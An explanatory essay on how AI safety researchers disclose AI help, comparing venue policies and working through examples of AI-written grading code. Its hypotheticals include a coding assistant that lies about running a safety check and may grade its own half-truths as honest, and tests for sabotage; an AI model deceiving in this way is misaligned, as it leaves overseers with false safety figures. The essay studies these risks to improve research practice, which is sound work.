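# Disclosing AI assistance in AI safety research

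## What counts as AI assistance, and who answers for the work

Disclosing AI assistance means telling readers how researchers used generative AI systems to produce a piece of work. AI assistance covers any such use, from fixing grammar to designing and running experiments. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 top computer science conferences. AI safety research is unusual because the tool and the object of study are the same kind of thing. For example, a researcher testing whether a model lies may use that model, or a closely related one, to write the test.

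AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and AI alignment is a narrower technical problem within it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as ensuring that the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems stay acceptably compatible with human values, even in worst-case or adversarial conditions. This gives the field a difficult burden of proof. A researcher can support the claim that a model plays chess well by pointing to its wins, but supporting the claim that a model will not deceive its users requires showing that deception does not happen, even when other people try to cause it.

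Some AI safety research appears in journals and conference proceedings, but a good deal appears in posts on research forums and company blogs, or in documents that AI companies publish about their own models. A system card is a report published with a new model that describes its abilities and safety tests. A risk report sets out how much danger the company thinks its models pose, and outsiders sometimes check it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One of its complaints was that a survey of model use was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, given the sample size and the framing of the questions.

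A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its main claim might be that a certain model, working as a coding assistant under certain monitoring, will not sabotage the code. That claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on test results. A faulty test therefore weakens every claim that rests on it, which is one reason to care who or what wrote the test.

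### AI at each stage of a safety study

Mohapatra and Pruthi divide the preparation of a paper into 21 tasks across five phases: idea generation, research design, data collection, data analysis, and writing and reporting. In a study of deception, AI can help in all five phases. The researcher might ask a model to survey earlier tests and suggest what they haven't covered, then to propose scenarios in which the model being studied would gain by lying. A model can write the code that runs the scenarios and generate a few thousand variations on them. Few research groups have enough people to grade thousands of replies, so a script or another model grades each one as honest or deceptive. A model may then look for patterns in the failures, offer an explanation and draft the paper.

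Mohapatra and Pruthi distinguish high human involvement, where the author supplies most of the contribution and supervises the AI's output closely, from low involvement, where the AI supplies most of it and the author checks loosely. A sentence such as "we used an AI model in the analysis" could describe either.

AI already does a large share of the work at the leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts the running time of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

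Neither number shows how much of the thinking AI does. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and an agent can run for hours without achieving much. OpenAI found that very little of its agents' output was high-level planning, and that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Measurement of this kind is new. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes publishing figures on how much AI research and development is done by AI, and on how well people oversee the agents doing it.

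Two experiments give better evidence about safety research than those figures, which describe AI development in general. In one, which Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

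The other experiment compared agents with a larger group of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

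In both experiments, the scoring standard came from outside the agents. People wrote the rubric for Anthropic's experiment, and the other experiment used scores from public benchmarks. By contrast, when Anthropic estimated how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, it had another instance of Claude judge them, and OpenAI used an AI classifier for a similar estimate.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

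A disclosure statement is the authors' declaration, in a paper or a submission form, of how they used AI. Authorship is credit in the form of a name on the paper. Accountability means that an identified person can explain and defend a claim, and bears the consequences if it is wrong. Provenance is the history of the work: who or what produced each part, when, and from what inputs. Someone else can reconstruct that history only from an audit trail, which consists of the drafts, logs and code history that accumulate during the work. The audit trail may include chat logs, which are saved exchanges between a person and a model.

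Suppose a researcher has a model write the grading code for a deception test, then writes every word of the paper by hand. The tested model gives 1,000 replies and lies in five of them. Four of the lies are half-truths, which the code marks as honest. The code has graded 996 replies correctly, yet the paper reports a deception rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.5%. An error of that size would hardly matter in a study of average performance, but a safety study is meant to find rare failures. Navaie makes the same point about benchmarks, arguing that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

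The prose would not reveal the error. An AI detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text, would ideally return a negative result, which would be correct. Authorship is just as simple, since one person did all the work and only that person is named on the paper.

Accountability is harder. The researcher bears the consequences if somebody finds the fault, but whether they can defend the 0.1% depends on how they checked the script before trusting it. Reading the code line by line or marking some replies by hand might have exposed the problem, although a random sample of 200 replies would have had only about a 59% chance of including any of the four missed lies. A researcher who simply ran the script is still answerable for the 0.1% but cannot explain it.

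Disclosure alone would not fix this. Knowing that a model wrote the grader helps a referee decide where to look, but the referee still wouldn't know what to look for. Provenance records would help more, because they would show which model wrote the script and from what instructions, whether that model was also the one being tested, and whether anyone changed the script after seeing the first results. Keeping these records is separate from disclosing the help, and a researcher could do either one alone.

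Suppose instead that the researcher writes and checks the grader by hand, and a model drafts the paper. The model has then produced the text but not the evidence, and the researcher can still be accountable for both. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of RecSys 2027, a recommender systems conference, ends with a statement that an AI mostly wrote it and that its human author takes full responsibility for the content.

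### Why an AI cannot be an author

Venues that disagree about much else hold nearly the same position on AI authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations guide medical journals, sets four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted or critically reviewed the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of the work. The model that wrote the grading code arguably meets the first condition but fails the last. ICMJE says chatbots should not be listed as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy ...".

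The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, adds a legal reason why an AI tool cannot be an author. The tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The Association for Computing Machinery's authorship criteria (ACM, 2023) require an author to be "an identifiable human being" who takes full responsibility for all the content. ACM rewrote its disclosure rule in May 2026 but kept this principle. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new text, under which all named authors are responsible for problematic content, whatever its source.

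NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, allows only humans to be authors. NeurIPS (2025) stated the rule without a reason. NeurIPS (2026), the handbook for its main track, explains that agents and language models cannot be authors because the human takes responsibility for the work.

One advantage of keeping AI off the author list on grounds of accountability, rather than contribution or originality, is that the argument holds however much the model did and however capable models become. A rule that excluded AI for contributing too little would already be hard to defend, because there are agents that design every experiment in a project.

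Journals also need someone to answer for a paper when something goes wrong. ICMJE expects the corresponding author to be available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data. ACM can reject a paper, retract it or penalize its authors. A model cannot take on these duties or be penalized. ICMJE lets human co-authors divide responsibility to some extent, since each should be able to identify who is responsible for which other parts. An author cannot name a model as the one responsible for a part, so the human authors must answer for what it contributed. ACM FAccT (2026), the author guide for ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, states that authors are "non-delegably responsible" for what they submit.

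A venue's rules can make authors responsible for a paper without ensuring that they understand it. ICMJE tells authors to review AI output carefully, but an editor generally can't see whether they did. The RecSys co-chair, who favours far more automation, concedes that in a fully automatic pipeline the authors may not know in detail how AI was used. They would still be liable for every line, including lines they might not be able to explain. The more stages AI takes over, the less safely a reader can assume that the authors understand what they submitted.

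### Where the rules part

The agreement does not extend to what authors must disclose. Treatment of the two versions of the deception study varies considerably between venues.

| Venue | Model writes the grading code, researcher writes the text | Researcher writes the grading code, model drafts the text |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Describe it in the cover letter and the methods section | Describe it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments |
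| ACM, rule of May 2026 | Describe it in detail in the methods section | No declaration |
| NeurIPS main track | Describe it if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method; basic code assistance is exempt | Any writing tool allowed; no declaration for editing help |
| ACM FAccT | ACM's rule on methods applies; the conference's own AI statement covers only manuscript preparation | Prohibited |

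The NeurIPS entry for grading code leaves the most to the author's judgment. A forty-line script that sorts replies into two categories looks like basic code assistance, but it also produces the paper's only result.

ACM and the NeurIPS main track try to limit disclosure to AI use that affects the results. The argument is that readers learn almost nothing from a note that AI polished the grammar, and the authors are responsible for the text either way.

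A broader approach is to have authors declare AI use for each task, including writing. ICMJE comes close, since it wants journals to require authors to declare any AI use in producing the work. Its *Use of AI by Authors* warns that nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Mohapatra and Pruthi would sort tasks by whether disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional.

Other venues restrict the use of AI in writing. FAccT forbids authors from generating text with a language model, though it allows help with grammar and formatting if they disclose it. NeurIPS (2026) has a separate policy for its Position Paper Track, where papers may be rejected without review if their authors break a commitment not to use AI.

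Navaie proposes basing record-keeping requirements on the claim at stake, with stricter requirements for safety research than for other work. The more severe and harder to reverse a possible failure is, the stricter the standard of evidence for a safety claim should be, and independent reviewers should be able to inspect the record. On that view, the grading script needs a much fuller history than the prose around it, regardless of who wrote each.

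## The case for disclosing only AI use that affects the results

People who would limit disclosure to AI use that affects the results want to treat AI models like other software. A paper usually names its statistical software, because a different program might have given a different estimate, but it rarely names the word processor. They argue that readers need to know how the evidence was produced and can rely on the authors for the rest.

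### The NeurIPS rule

The NeurIPS main track follows this principle. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors to describe their use of a language model in the experimental setup section if it was an "important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". They did not have to mention spell checkers, grammar suggestions, "programming aid for editing purposes", or any writing, editing or formatting help that did not affect the core methodology, rigour or originality of the research. The organisers asked authors to report such help in a separate survey to learn how common it was.

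A team that used a model to invent its test scenarios would probably have had to describe this, but a team that used the same model to rewrite its introduction would not. The second team would still have been responsible for the introduction's accuracy. NeurIPS reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication status for violations, and gave the example of using a model's references without checking that they existed and were appropriate.

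NeurIPS kept the central test in 2026 but changed some of the wording around it. The rule now covers agents as well as language models, and it explicitly states that invented citations violate the code of conduct. It also gives an example of a use that authors must describe, which is using a language model as a search heuristic (a rule of thumb that steers a program towards promising solutions) in a paper about that method. An author would hardly leave out the subject of the paper, so the example helps little with borderline cases.

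The most important change for safety research is to the exemption for code, which went from "programming aid for editing purposes" to "basic code assistance". The old phrase suggests tidying up code the author had already written, while the new one could also cover code a model wrote from scratch, if the author considers it basic.

### Why writing help might not need a declaration

NeurIPS says little about why writing help should be exempt. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue for the exemption at length in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, reversing a position that some of them had defended in print two years earlier. They define writing assistance as using AI to revise existing text for grammar, style and readability. They consider and reject three arguments for requiring authors to disclose it.

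Hosseini and colleagues dispute the argument that a mandate stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work. They say that AI is becoming part of ordinary writing software, and that nobody keeps track of when they used a thesaurus. In their view, such tools increasingly contribute too little to need acknowledgment. They compare them to the post office, which researchers don't acknowledge even though a project that collects samples may depend on it. In response to the objection that AI does far more than a dictionary, they argue that a mandate can increase transparency only if journals can enforce it, and that journals can't reliably detect AI text.

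The enforcement argument would also make it voluntary to declare AI use in data analysis, since journals can't reliably detect undeclared use there either. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Hosseini has since made a similar point about authorship. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) note that journals could never reliably tell an investigator's prose from a paid writer's, and that this did not make ghost authorship acceptable.

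Another argument for a mandate is that it lets readers treat AI-assisted passages with more caution. Hosseini and colleagues say that for this to work, authors would have to specify the tool, the prompt and the sentences affected. Few will go to that trouble, and the likely result is a blanket statement that ChatGPT improved the readability of the text. This is their best point, because a reader who learns that a model changed some unknown part of a paper has no reason to doubt any particular sentence.

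The remaining argument for declarations is that they help editors apply their journals' policies. Hosseini and colleagues answer that no journal had banned AI for writing assistance, so there was nothing to enforce except the duty to declare. They also warn that a reviewer who reads the declaration may guess that English is not the author's first language and judge the paper more harshly. They would prefer an optional checkbox in the submission system, visible only after publication. Their point about enforcement is weaker at venues that restrict AI writing, as the NeurIPS Position Paper Track now does, because editors there have a rule to apply.

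The argument so far concerns revision. Hosseini and colleagues treat text that a model generates from scratch differently, because the model draws on earlier publications and may obscure where an idea came from. They accept that revision can gradually become generation, but think the two can still be distinguished because a model does what the user requests, so someone who asks for better grammar gets better grammar.

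A footnote in Hosseini and colleagues' own paper casts doubt on this. One of their peer reviewers imagined asking a model to improve and shorten the sentence "we didn't find any difference between male and female participants" and getting back "no difference was found across genders". The user asked only for better, shorter wording, but the new sentence is about gender instead of sex. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that authors must check revised text. The example also shows that the user's request doesn't determine what kind of change the model makes.

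Journals also have trouble drawing this line. Matsubara (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require a declaration when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text, but not when it checks grammar or spelling. An author who uses AI to fix one clumsy sentence could fall under either rule.

### When disclosure becomes mandatory

A more general test comes from Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*. They would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when someone employs the AI directly, with a specific goal in mind. It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports the study's conclusions, or directly affects the content of the research or publication. In practice, an author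 must disclose any of the following:

- using AI to make decisions that directly affect the results
- using AI to generate content, data or images
- using AI to analyse content, data or images

This is stricter than the NeurIPS rule. If a model drafts a paper from the author's notes, it has generated content, so Resnik and Hosseini would require a declaration where NeurIPS would not. However, their test covers only intentional use. Resnik and colleagues point out that AI is now built into search engines, scholarly indexes and laboratory equipment, and a researcher may rely on it without choosing to. It could still affect a result, for instance by ranking an important earlier study so low that the researcher never sees it.

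Resnik and colleagues come close to requiring disclosure whenever an agent carries out research on its own, since such agents can do everything on the list. They want authors to report the agent's name and version and what it did, including whether it designed or ran the experiments, so that the disclosure covers any substantive difference the agent might have made.

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It is a consultation draft of an international standard for research articles in all fields. Authors would disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, they would ask whether a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how the research was done or to assess its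 reliability. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar or polish the text is generally exempt if it doesn't change the meaning, but several minor uses can together require disclosure.

### Results that a reader can check

The strongest general argument for a narrow rule is that people can judge a checkable result without knowing who produced it. This is clearest in mathematics, where if a computer proof checker accepts a proof, as it can for many of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026, the theorem is true whether a person or a model found the proof.

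Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, applies this reasoning to journals. He has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, and thinks an editor's job is to find out whether an argument is sound and whether the evidence supports it. Reviewers often work without knowing who the authors are, because the authors' identity has no bearing on a paper's merits. In his view, whether a model drafted the text has no bearing on them either. He thinks a journal needs a guarantor, a named person who is accountable for the claims and the sources.

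This works well for a philosophy paper, where the whole argument is on the page, but less well for an experiment, where a reviewer sees only a summary of what happened. In *Provenance, Not Prohibition*, Johnson (2026) argues that the main risk of AI in publishing is the loss of provenance, and wants readers to be able to trace how authors produced and verified their claims and analyses. Schuklenk's own position seems to allow for some of this. He co-wrote *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a short declaration in every paper, and for detail about AI use wherever a reader needs it to judge a study's validity.

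It also matters whether anyone does the checking. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found invented citations in at least 53. The NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, was much stricter, stating that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the entire document.

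A bad reference doesn't change a measurement, as the board says, but it is some evidence of how carefully the authors checked everything else. References are among the easiest parts of a paper to verify, and these got past at least three reviewers each. Errors in code are harder to find, and NeurIPS encourages authors to submit their code but doesn't require reviewers to read supplementary material. The main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, so many reviewers probably don't read it.

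The other part of the argument is that trivial declarations make important ones easier to miss. *When Exercise ECG and Stress Echocardiography Disagree*, a 2026 cardiology paper, has a six-sentence section on AI use, which reports that ChatGPT helped with the English and the design of the figures but had no part in the data, the analysis or the conclusions. It is plausible, though only a guess, that if every paper had a section like this, readers would learn to skip it, even in the one paper where it discloses that a model graded the results.

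The cardiology declaration is still informative, because it rules out AI use in the analysis, which silence would not have done. Weaver and colleagues point out that when a paper has no declaration, the authors may have used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, hidden a substantial use, or never considered the question. One option in their consultation is a single sentence confirming that the authors did not use AI above the threshold. This would fit a narrow rule well, since it is short and does not require authors to mention grammar checkers. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes instead that authors tell the editor about all their AI use and tell readers only about the uses that could influence the science.

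### Three cases from safety research

Suppose a researcher tests a coding assistant for sabotage and writes, "We saw no sabotage in 300 trials, but the true rate could be as high as 1%." The researcher asks a model to tighten the prose, and it cuts this to "We saw no sabotage in 300 trials." The shorter sentence is true, but it makes the assistant sound safer. If the true rate were 1%, the researcher would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no sabotage in 300 trials. At that rate, an assistant that handled 10,000 tasks a day would sabotage about 100 of them.

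NeurIPS would class this as editing and exempt it. Resnik and Hosseini's test is harder to apply, because the edit directly affected the paper's content, but they don't count editing for grammar, spelling or organisation as substantial. Under either rule, disclosure depends on whether the author notices the missing caveat. An author who notices will put it back and have nothing to declare, while one who doesn't will honestly believe that the model only polished the prose.

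A broader mandate would not help much, because a note that AI was used to improve readability doesn't show what was cut. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* recommends declarations precise enough to show the draft before and after the AI's changes, and a reader who compared the two would find the cut. In this case a reader who knows some statistics can work out the 1% from the number of trials, but if the cut had removed a caveat that the assistant seemed to recognise some of the trials as tests, the reader could not recover it.

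The case is much clearer when a model writes the scoring script. In the deception study described earlier, the grading code changed the deception rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, so it affected the result. Earp and colleagues say that AI help with statistical code may need to be described in the methods section in enough detail for an outsider to evaluate it. An author who is unsure whether the NeurIPS exemption for basic code applies can consider how the script affects the results rather than how hard it was to write.

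If the researcher publishes the grading script and all the replies, anyone can grade them again, and who wrote the script matters much less. Safety researchers can't always publish every reply, because some may contain dangerous instructions. Readers then have to take the 0.1% largely on trust, and an account of who wrote the script and how the researchers checked it is some of the best evidence they can get.

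The hardest case is when a model suggests which failures to look for. Suppose it lists ten ways a coding assistant might sabotage a project, and the researcher tests for all ten, finds nothing, and concludes that the assistant is safe. That conclusion could be wrong if there is an eleventh way that neither the model nor the researcher thought of. Readers could find the code sound and reproduce every number without discovering the missing test.

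When a model suggests what to test and the researcher decides, the researcher has to guess whether the model affected the results. NeurIPS's rule covers using models to implement a method, and the suggestions came before that. Resnik and Hosseini ask whether AI made decisions that directly affected the results, but here the researcher made the decisions. To know how much difference the suggestions made, the researcher would need to know what they would have tested without them. The draft by Weaver and colleagues is clearer, because it covers human judgement influenced by AI output, even if a person later verified the result.

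Weaver and colleagues advise authors to disclose AI use in doubtful cases. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of what journal editors expect, gives the same advice but warns that it is less simple than it sounds, because editors' thresholds are unclear. In safety research, a model's suggestions can shape a study from the start, so an author who followed this advice would disclose much more than the NeurIPS rule requires.

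## The case for declaring AI use task by task in every paper

Authors who have to judge whether an AI use affected their results will sometimes judge wrongly, and readers won't find out. A conference or journal can remove that judgment by making authors declare every use, or by listing tasks and stating which ones they must declare. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, has tried both. Authors submitting to its 2026 conference had to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists 28 tasks, requires authors to declare AI help with 12 of them, and recommends declaring it for the other 16.

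### From "any use" to lists of tasks

A blanket disclosure rule is easy to write, but it leaves authors with little idea of what to report. It applies equally to someone who asked a model for a synonym and someone whose agents ran every experiment, and both could try to comply by writing "we used ChatGPT".

The *Science* journals lifted their ban on AI-written text in November 2023, according to *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, in Times Higher Education. At first, one rule covered every use of AI. Authors had to mention it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments, and give the full prompt in the methods section. The current rule varies by use, according to Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy*, a commercial guide for authors. Authors declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments. They describe AI data analysis in the methods section, along with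 any code that a model wrote or changed in a way that affects what the code does. In each case they give the model's name and version. They don't have to declare literature searches or help with clarity of language.

Other bodies' rules vary. ICMJE kept a blanket rule when it added a section on AI in January 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it tells authors to disclose which tool they used, and for what purpose, at any stage of preparing a manuscript. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, describe an ACM policy under which authors had to disclose their AI use fully, preferably in the acknowledgments. ACM has since narrowed that rule, and since May 2026 it has asked for a description only of uses in the research itself. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did not require any declaration in 2026.

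Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* treats AI use in research separately from AI use in writing. It asks authors to report research uses, including any code they wrote or edited with AI, in the methods section. Writing help goes in a separate declaration, unless AI only checked basic grammar, spelling or punctuation. Elsevier also advises authors to keep a record of how they used AI while preparing the manuscript, such as prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and expects them to be able to produce documentation if an editor asks.

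AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has adopted nearly the same lists as ICLR for 2027. Both conferences use desk rejection, which means turning a paper down without a full review.

| Body | What authors must declare | Where | Detail | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any AI use in producing the work | Cover letter and the relevant section of the paper | Which tool, how and for what purpose | Correction; misconduct in some circumstances |
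| Elsevier | Research uses, and writing help beyond basic language checks | Methods section for research; separate declaration for writing | Tool, purpose and oversight; also version and developer for research uses; records if editors ask | Possible rejection for invented references |
| ACM, rule of May 2026 | Uses in the research itself | Methods section | A detailed description | Rejection, retraction or penalties for authors who break its rules |
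| ICML 2026 | Nothing, though it encourages authors to explain notable uses in their methodology | Authors choose | Authors choose | None for staying silent |
| ICLR 2026 | Any use | Paper and submission form | How authors used the model | Desk rejection |
| ICLR 2027 | 12 listed tasks, with 16 more recommended | Mandatory section of the paper, and submission form | Which tasks, and how authors checked the work | Possible desk rejection for a model's falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation |
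| AISTATS 2027 | Nearly the same required tasks as ICLR; authors who used no AI must say so | Statement just before the references, and submission form | How authors used the tools | Desk rejection if the statement is missing |

The penalties apply to different failures. AISTATS rejects papers that have no statement. Organisers can check for one in seconds, but a paper whose statement omits an AI-written grading script would still pass. ICMJE's policy is the most direct because it treats nondisclosure itself as possible misconduct.

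### ICLR's 2026 rule

ICLR based its 2026 rule on its Code of Ethics, which states that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged" and that contributors should expect credit. The rule covered everything from improving grammar to generating research ideas, writing experiment code and analysing results. ICLR required a human author accountable for the research even if a model produced all of it.

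Credit is an odd basis for the rule, because a model can't be an author and doesn't benefit from acknowledgment. It also gives no reason to treat tasks differently, since correcting a comma and grading a thousand answers are both contributions. A reader deciding whether to believe a deception rate wants to know which contributions could have changed it, but the 2026 policy gave authors no guidance on identifying them.

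In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would enforce the policy by desk-rejecting papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. This penalty was narrower than the rule, which required disclosure of any use. Organisers used AI detectors to pick out suspicious papers. Because detectors can wrongly flag human writing, organisers acted only when an area chair, a senior organiser who oversees a group of papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

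That was fair to authors whose prose merely looked artificial, but it meant that authors who hid their AI use were most likely to be penalized if they had also been careless. A researcher who had a model write the experiment code, checked the references and didn't disclose the model's role would probably have left no evidence for an area chair to find.

### The 2027 lists

The 2027 policy puts the statement in its own section, which doesn't count toward the page limit, so authors lose no space by being thorough. ICLR's author guidelines require this statement but only recommend one on reproducibility, where authors point to the code, data and other material needed to repeat the work. For an AI-written experiment, the reproducibility statement could be more useful, because it would help a reader check the work.

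The 12 required tasks include proposing hypotheses, designing experiments or giving feedback on them, generating synthetic data, implementing methods, interpreting results, and several tasks involving mathematical claims and proofs. The recommended list includes drafting, editing, brainstorming, searching the literature and making figures. In general, authors must declare help with the substance of the research, while declaring help with its presentation is optional. This is similar to the NeurIPS rule, except that authors use a list of named tasks instead of deciding what counts as "important".

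Translation is an exception. An author who writes in Korean and has a model translate the paper must declare the translation, while an author who has a model draft the introduction doesn't have to declare that. Either kind of help could change a claim's meaning. Reviewers can also infer from a translation declaration that the author probably isn't a native English speaker, which is the harm Hosseini and colleagues feared from mandatory declarations.

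For safety research, the most awkward boundary concerns code. ICLR requires authors to declare AI help to "implement methods" but only recommends declaring help to "create or edit software code", and in machine learning, implementing a method usually means writing code. ICLR may have meant to separate code that carries out a paper's main idea from incidental scripts, such as one that renames files. The grading script for a deception test could fall into either category, and it was also a borderline case under the NeurIPS exemption for basic code.

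Whether a task is classed as required or recommended affects what readers can infer when a paper doesn't mention it. ICLR's template has authors sort the required tasks into those where they used AI, those where they didn't, and those that don't apply. For recommended tasks, authors list only those where they used AI. Suppose a paper used AI to write its grader. If that counts as a required task, failing to declare it makes the paper's statement false, but if it counts only as creating code, which is a recommended task, leaving it out breaks no rule.

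AISTATS has the same problem, since it requires authors to declare substantive AI help with implementing methods but only recommends declaring help with code. The test that Manusights attributes to the *Science* journals is easier to apply, because authors can usually tell whether an edit changed what a program does. Elsevier avoids the problem by having authors declare any AI help with research code.

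There is a similar overlap when a model suggests which kinds of sabotage to test for. This is arguably help with experiment design, which authors must declare, but they could also call it brainstorming, which is optional to declare. A cautious author would declare it, and ICLR could resolve the ambiguity by adding one example to the list.

### A completed statement

Suppose a team tests whether a coding assistant, Model T, lies about having run a safety check. An AI model writes 2,000 scenarios in which Model T could skip the check and hide the fact. The model also writes the test harness, which is the program that runs the scenarios and records the answers, and then grades each answer as honest or deceptive. The team finds 12 lies, a rate of 0.6%, and writes the paper itself, using AI only to format the references. Following ICLR's template, its statement might read:

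> We used generative AI tools to generate a synthetic data set (2,000 test scenarios), implement methods (the test harness) and support qualitative data analysis (grading the answers). We also used AI tools to format references. We did not use generative AI tools to propose hypotheses, design experiments, clean data, translate text or interpret results. The paper contains no theoretical models, mathematical claims or proofs. We reviewed all AI-assisted work. Two authors tested the harness, and one author read a sample of the scenarios and grades. We take responsibility for the final content.

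This task-by-task declaration shows that AI produced the questions, the program that ran them and the scores, so the 0.6% depends on AI work at every step. It also shows that people chose the hypothesis and interpreted the result. A reviewer with limited time would know to start with the grading. The sentence "we used an AI model in the analysis" would have conveyed almost none of this.

Some entries are debatable. Grading answers isn't on either of ICLR's lists, so the team put it under qualitative data analysis. Another team might call it interpreting results, or treat the grader as an ordinary part of the experimental setup and mention it only in the methods section. Anyone comparing papers would have to look in several places. The team also states that AI did not design the experiment, although the scenarios largely determine what the experiment tests.

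The template's most serious omission is that it has no place for the tool's name or version, so the statement would be the same whether Model T or an unrelated model did the work. If Model T doesn't classify half-truths as lies, it may give half-truths and then mark them as honest when it grades its own answers. An unrelated model might make the same mistake, but if the statement named it, readers would at least know that Model T had not graded itself.

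Authors might have a reason not to name the tool. ICLR reviews papers anonymously and desk-rejects any that reveal who wrote them, and a team at an AI company could reveal its identity by naming an unreleased model. The team could still state whether the tool was the model being tested or a closely related one, without naming either.

The sentence about checking is also vague. Suppose the author read 100 randomly chosen answers that the grader had marked as honest, and agreed with every grade. At the usual 95% confidence level, the grader could still be missing lies in about 3% of such answers, or some 60 lies in the whole study, compared with the 12 that the paper reports. The sentence would be worded the same way if the author had read only ten answers, which would show very little.

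ICLR encourages authors to give as much detail as they want, so the team could fix most of this in two sentences:

> An earlier model from Model T's developer wrote the scenarios and the harness and graded the answers. One author regraded 100 randomly chosen answers marked as honest and found no errors.

These sentences would probably help a reader more than the rest of the statement. A team that only fills in the template has no cue to write them. Even the longer version doesn't show what instructions the model received or whether anyone changed the grader after seeing the first results.

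The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) sort AI use into four levels of automation, from minimal to high, and recommend fuller disclosure as the level rises. Fixing grammar counts as minimal, while generating synthetic data and having agents write code count as high. For high automation, the university recommends keeping a notebook of the prompts, context documents, outputs, model versions and times. Model T's testers would therefore need a notebook as well as their statement.

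ICLR requires more disclosure from reviewers than from authors. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a language model for any part of a review to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. The difference is partly practical, since a review may involve one short exchange and an experiment may involve thousands.

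### Whether a list helps authors

A fixed list can remind authors of uses they would otherwise leave out, though it might also encourage them to tick boxes without thinking. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form called DAISY, which asks authors about their AI use and generates a statement from the answers. They designed it after reviewing the policies of 11 publishers and 100 recent publications and holding sessions with 11 academics. They then had 31 authors write one statement with the form and another without it.

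The statements written with DAISY were 127 characters longer on average, about one extra sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors preferred them to their own unaided statements as long as they could edit the text. Authors were also no less comfortable disclosing their AI use, which surprised the researchers, because authors often worry about how readers will judge it. The study is small, and a complete statement can still be false, for example if an author wrongly remembers checking every grade.

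Researchers may forget what AI did by the time they disclose it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people did creative tasks alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often misremembered whether an idea or sentence had been theirs or the AI's, most often when the work had been mixed. A research team may fill in ICLR's section months after a model wrote the first version of the harness. The list would help the team remember to consider the harness, but they would need notes from the time to know who wrote which part.

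### Reasoning transparency

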